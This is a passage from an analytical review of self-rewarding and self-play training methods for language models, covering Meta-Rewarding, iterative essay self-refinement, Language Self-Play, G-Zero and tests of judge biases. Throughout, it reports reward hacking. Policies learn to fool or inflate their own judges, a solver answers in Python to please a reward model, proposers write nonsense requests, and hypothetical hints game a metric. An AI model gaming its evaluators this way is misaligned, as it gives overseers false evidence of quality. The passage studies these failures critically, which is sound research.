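*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that progress stops if a model's responses improve but its judging doesn't. The model already writes responses and judges them. The method adds a third role, meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its judgments of the same response and picks the better one. The model then trains on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of responses.

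The method also controls length. For each prompt, it treats the responses with scores near the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the preferred response. The rejected response is the longest in a similar tier at the bottom. If the best score is 4.8, the worst is 3.8 and the top tier covers 40% of the range, every response scoring at least 4.4 is in the top tier. A 1,500-character response that scores 4.5 would then be chosen over a 2,500-character response that scores 4.8.

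The table shows AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods use the length control and start at 25.5%.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Responses stayed close to 2,000 characters on average, so padding can't explain these gains. Self-rewarding nearly stopped improving in the fourth round, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it fell from 28.2% to 27.3%. The meta-judge version kept improving on both tests, although its lead on Arena-Hard, where it scored 29.1%, is within the margin of error.

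It is less clear that a better judge caused the difference. On 170 pairs of responses, the original model agreed with GPT-4's preference 56.0% of the time, and the final model with the meta-judge 57.4%. The standard error is almost 4 points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

Training also gave the judge new biases. In the first round, the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons. By the second round, it did so in 98%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This judge had become more lenient, whereas the judge in Zhou's experiment was unchanged and accepted more wrong answers because they had become more convincing. The two effects could occur together, and a reader could not tell them apart from a rising score alone. The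 later rounds stopped training the judge and trained only on pairs of responses.

*Meta-Rewarding* compares self-generated rewards with a learned reward model. When the model's own judgments chose the pairs in the first round, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.9%, against 24.6% when Starling-RM-34B, a large learned reward model, chose them. *Meta-Rewarding* suggests that the reward model's preference for length may explain its lower score. The result favours self-judging, but it covers only one reward model and one round, which is too short to show which reward would fail first. The evaluator was again a version of GPT-4. Adjusting for length removes one preference that the evaluator probably shares with the judge, but leaves others, such as a preference for neat formatting.

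Later work is more cautious about the approach. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues had also found little improvement. Chen and colleagues write in their survey of self-improvement that self-rewarding loops hack their own judges.

### Rewriting an essay without training

Human ratings provide the clearest evidence of hacking on an open-ended task. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. In one role the model scored an essay and suggested improvements, and in the other it rewrote the essay, five times in all. As in Wahi's agent experiments, the model's weights did not change.

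Both roles used a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, with scores from 1 to 10. Human annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, used the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

People and the model gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting continued, the model's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores were much lower and fell at the last rewrite. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or later declined. Research on refining literary translations has found something similar. Chen and colleagues report that, across nine models and seven language pairs, refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

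Pan and colleagues then gave the essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier drafts or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier drafts. When both saw the same number, the gap was clear, and it was wider with three drafts than with one. The gap therefore seems to have depended more on the judge and the writer sharing a conversation than on their being the same model.

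This suggests that a system revising its own text could take the simple precaution of having a copy with no memory of the conversation assess the result. The precaution is unlikely to work as well in training, because repeated updates can store in the weights what Pan's writer could learn only from the conversation. Yuan's judge and Zhou's judge both saw each response without any history, and Zhou's policy still learned to fool its judge.

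GPT-4 was less affected. Its scores were still higher than the human ratings, but the human ratings rose for the later drafts. Two models are too few to establish that the problem shrinks as models improve.

### Self-play with a quality score

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to ordinary requests. A single copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct acts as both the proposer, which writes a request, and the solver, which answers it several times. The solver's reward comes from a learned reward model, so the system generates its own data but not its main reward. The proposer earns the negative of the solver's average reward, which rewards it for writing requests that the solver answers badly.

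A meaningless request can do this as well as a difficult one. Kuba and colleagues found that self-play sometimes degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model from OpenAssistant, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when the user had not asked for code. They also note that higher scores from this reward model did not improve AlpacaEval results with any of their training methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts.

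They responded by adding a self-judging reward. A frozen copy of the original model scores each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the request is clear and whether the response is helpful, and both roles receive the total. For example, if the solver averages −2 on a nonsensical request and −0.5 on a hard but clear one, the proposer earns 2 and 0.5 without the quality score. If the exchanges have quality scores of 1 and 6, those rewards become 3 and 6.5, so the clear request now earns more. The fix depends on scale, since a reward model whose scores varied by dozens of points would overwhelm a seven-point bonus.

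GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing prompts | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Existing prompts, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| Existing prompts, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

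Kuba and colleagues compare these figures with one-third, assuming that a model playing against itself would win, tie and lose equally often. Without the share of losses, it is hard to tell how much better the trained models were. The quality score helped most when self-play followed ordinary training. On one set of conversational prompts, the win rate was 28.7% before self-play, 36.3% after self-play without the quality score and 46.3% with it. Results on Koala, a set of requests typical of chatbot users, got worse.

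The Python episode suggests that a separate evaluator can expose a crude exploit. GPT-4o is less likely to expose a subtle one, because the quality score rewards clear, well-organised responses in a form the user will like, and a model judge tends to favour the same things. In one printed example, from after 1,000 iterations, the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres. The solver's response was tidy and divided into sections, but it put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface value, when it is about 11 times. A fact check would catch this error even though the request has no single right answer.

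Kuba and colleagues say the quality score could let training continue more or less indefinitely. But *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that long self-play without human text or human partners would not preserve the quality of a model's natural language, even if the model had learned from human text. The frozen copy and the KL penalty in Kuba's system both counteract this decline. Testing whether they are strong enough would require human ratings from a much longer run.

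### Rewarding the effect of a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, several of whom also developed R-Zero, remove the judge from training altogether. A proposer writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$. The solver first answers without the hint, producing a response $a$ of $T$ tokens. The proposer's reward is based on how much less probable the hint makes that response:

$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big].$$

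If the average log-probability of a token is −0.8 without the hint and −1.0 with it, $\delta$ is 0.2. Huang and colleagues reason that $\delta$ is large only when the request is difficult for the solver and the hint gives it new information. The solver then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the second response to the first when given only the request.

But $\delta$ measures change, and a hint can change a response without improving it. The hint "Answer in French" would make an English response extremely improbable and earn a large reward on almost any request. It would also avoid both penalties that Huang and colleagues add against exploits. One applies only to hints longer than 200 characters, and the other penalizes similar requests, whatever their hints.

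A later filter offers some protection by discarding the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$ before the solver trains on them, because large values may come from hints that give away the answer. But the filter always keeps the other half, so if most hints became disruptive, some would pass. The median $\delta$ rose between the first and second rounds. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the proposer finding more sophisticated hints for a stronger solver, but a proposer that had learned to write more disruptive hints would produce the same rise.

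The method's theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. It bounds how far the solver ends up from the best policy, but the bound loosens with the errors that arise when the hinted response isn't better. The method doesn't check whether the hinted response is better.

The evaluation's mix of tests included IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The table gives the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed strictly.

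| Test | Scored by | Qwen3-8B-Base, before and after two rounds | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Qwen3-235B | 8.9% → 8.5% | 24.1% → 27.9% |
| IFEval | Program | 43.1% → 43.8% | 58.4% → 59.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Answer key | 10.4% → 11.2% | 5.9% → 6.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Answer key | 7.2% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 0.6% |

Training used no judge, so the evaluator can't have inherited its biases from one. The hints could still introduce shared preferences, because they teach the solver a certain structure and style. The only sizeable gain in conversation was on Llama, and it was judged by a single model. Conversation didn't improve on Qwen. The tests scored by programs and answer keys don't depend on style. They show small gains on instructions and one larger gain in mathematics, equal to between one and two of the 30 questions. These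 tests are reasonable evidence that the training did no harm, but they can't show that the model's essays or advice improved, even though writing and advice made up almost half of the training pairs.

In the same evaluation, training on votes with R-Zero raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.4% to 14.9% but lowered the share of IFEval prompts that Qwen followed from 43.1% to 37.6%. On Llama, R-Zero lowered every score. A later data-free system, *J-Zero* (2026), brings back a judge as a third role beside the proposer and the solver.

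### Length, formatting and tone

How useful a second model is as an evaluator depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 examples in which a superficial feature might mislead them. The feature was length in a third of the examples, formatting in another third, and a confident or professional tone in the rest. Each judge chose between responses, both with a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response) and without one. The table shows how often six of the judges chose correctly.

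| Judge | Length, without → with rubric | Formatting, without → with rubric | Tone, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% → 66% | 40% → 52% | 48% → 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 78% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% → 68% | 28% → 74% | 50% → 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% → 76% | 46% → 82% | 48% → 94% |
| RM-R1 (learned reward model) | 58% → 78% | 34% → 50% | 50% → 66% |
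| Nemotron-BRRM (learned reward model) | 42% → 68% | 36% → 58% | 50% → 70% |

Random choice between two responses would be right half the time. Without a rubric, all nine judges averaged between 36% and 54%, so most did no better than chance and some clearly preferred the worse response. Each percentage comes from only 50 examples and has a standard error of up to 7 points, but the pattern is consistent across developers. A policy that learned to raise its score from one of these judges by using more headings or a more confident tone would probably score higher with several others too. The two learned reward models did about as well as the general models without a rubric, so the test gives no reason to think that prompting a model to judge avoids these biases.

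Rubrics helped every judge on all three kinds of example. This is good evidence that rubrics make a fixed judge less superficial, but Yu and colleagues tested the judges on existing responses and did not train a policy against them. Even with a rubric, the best average accuracy was 84%, which leaves errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

A rubric also does not guarantee accurate scores. Pan's judge had one, with sample essays and scores, and still overrated the essays it had helped to rewrite. One of the five criteria used by Yuan's judge directly rewarded presentation, giving a point to a response that was well organised and clearly in the voice of an AI assistant. The wording of a rubric can matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues found that their list agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, while another five-point scale agreed on only 26.6% when the same model applied it.

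A rubric probably helps most when it requires specific content that good presentation can't replace. For a question about treating a burn, "tells the reader to cool the burn under running water" is harder to satisfy with style than "clear and helpful." Writing such a criterion requires knowing what a good answer should contain. If the policy writes its own rubric and has wrongly learned that butter helps a burn, the rubric may reward that advice, however carefully the judge applies it.
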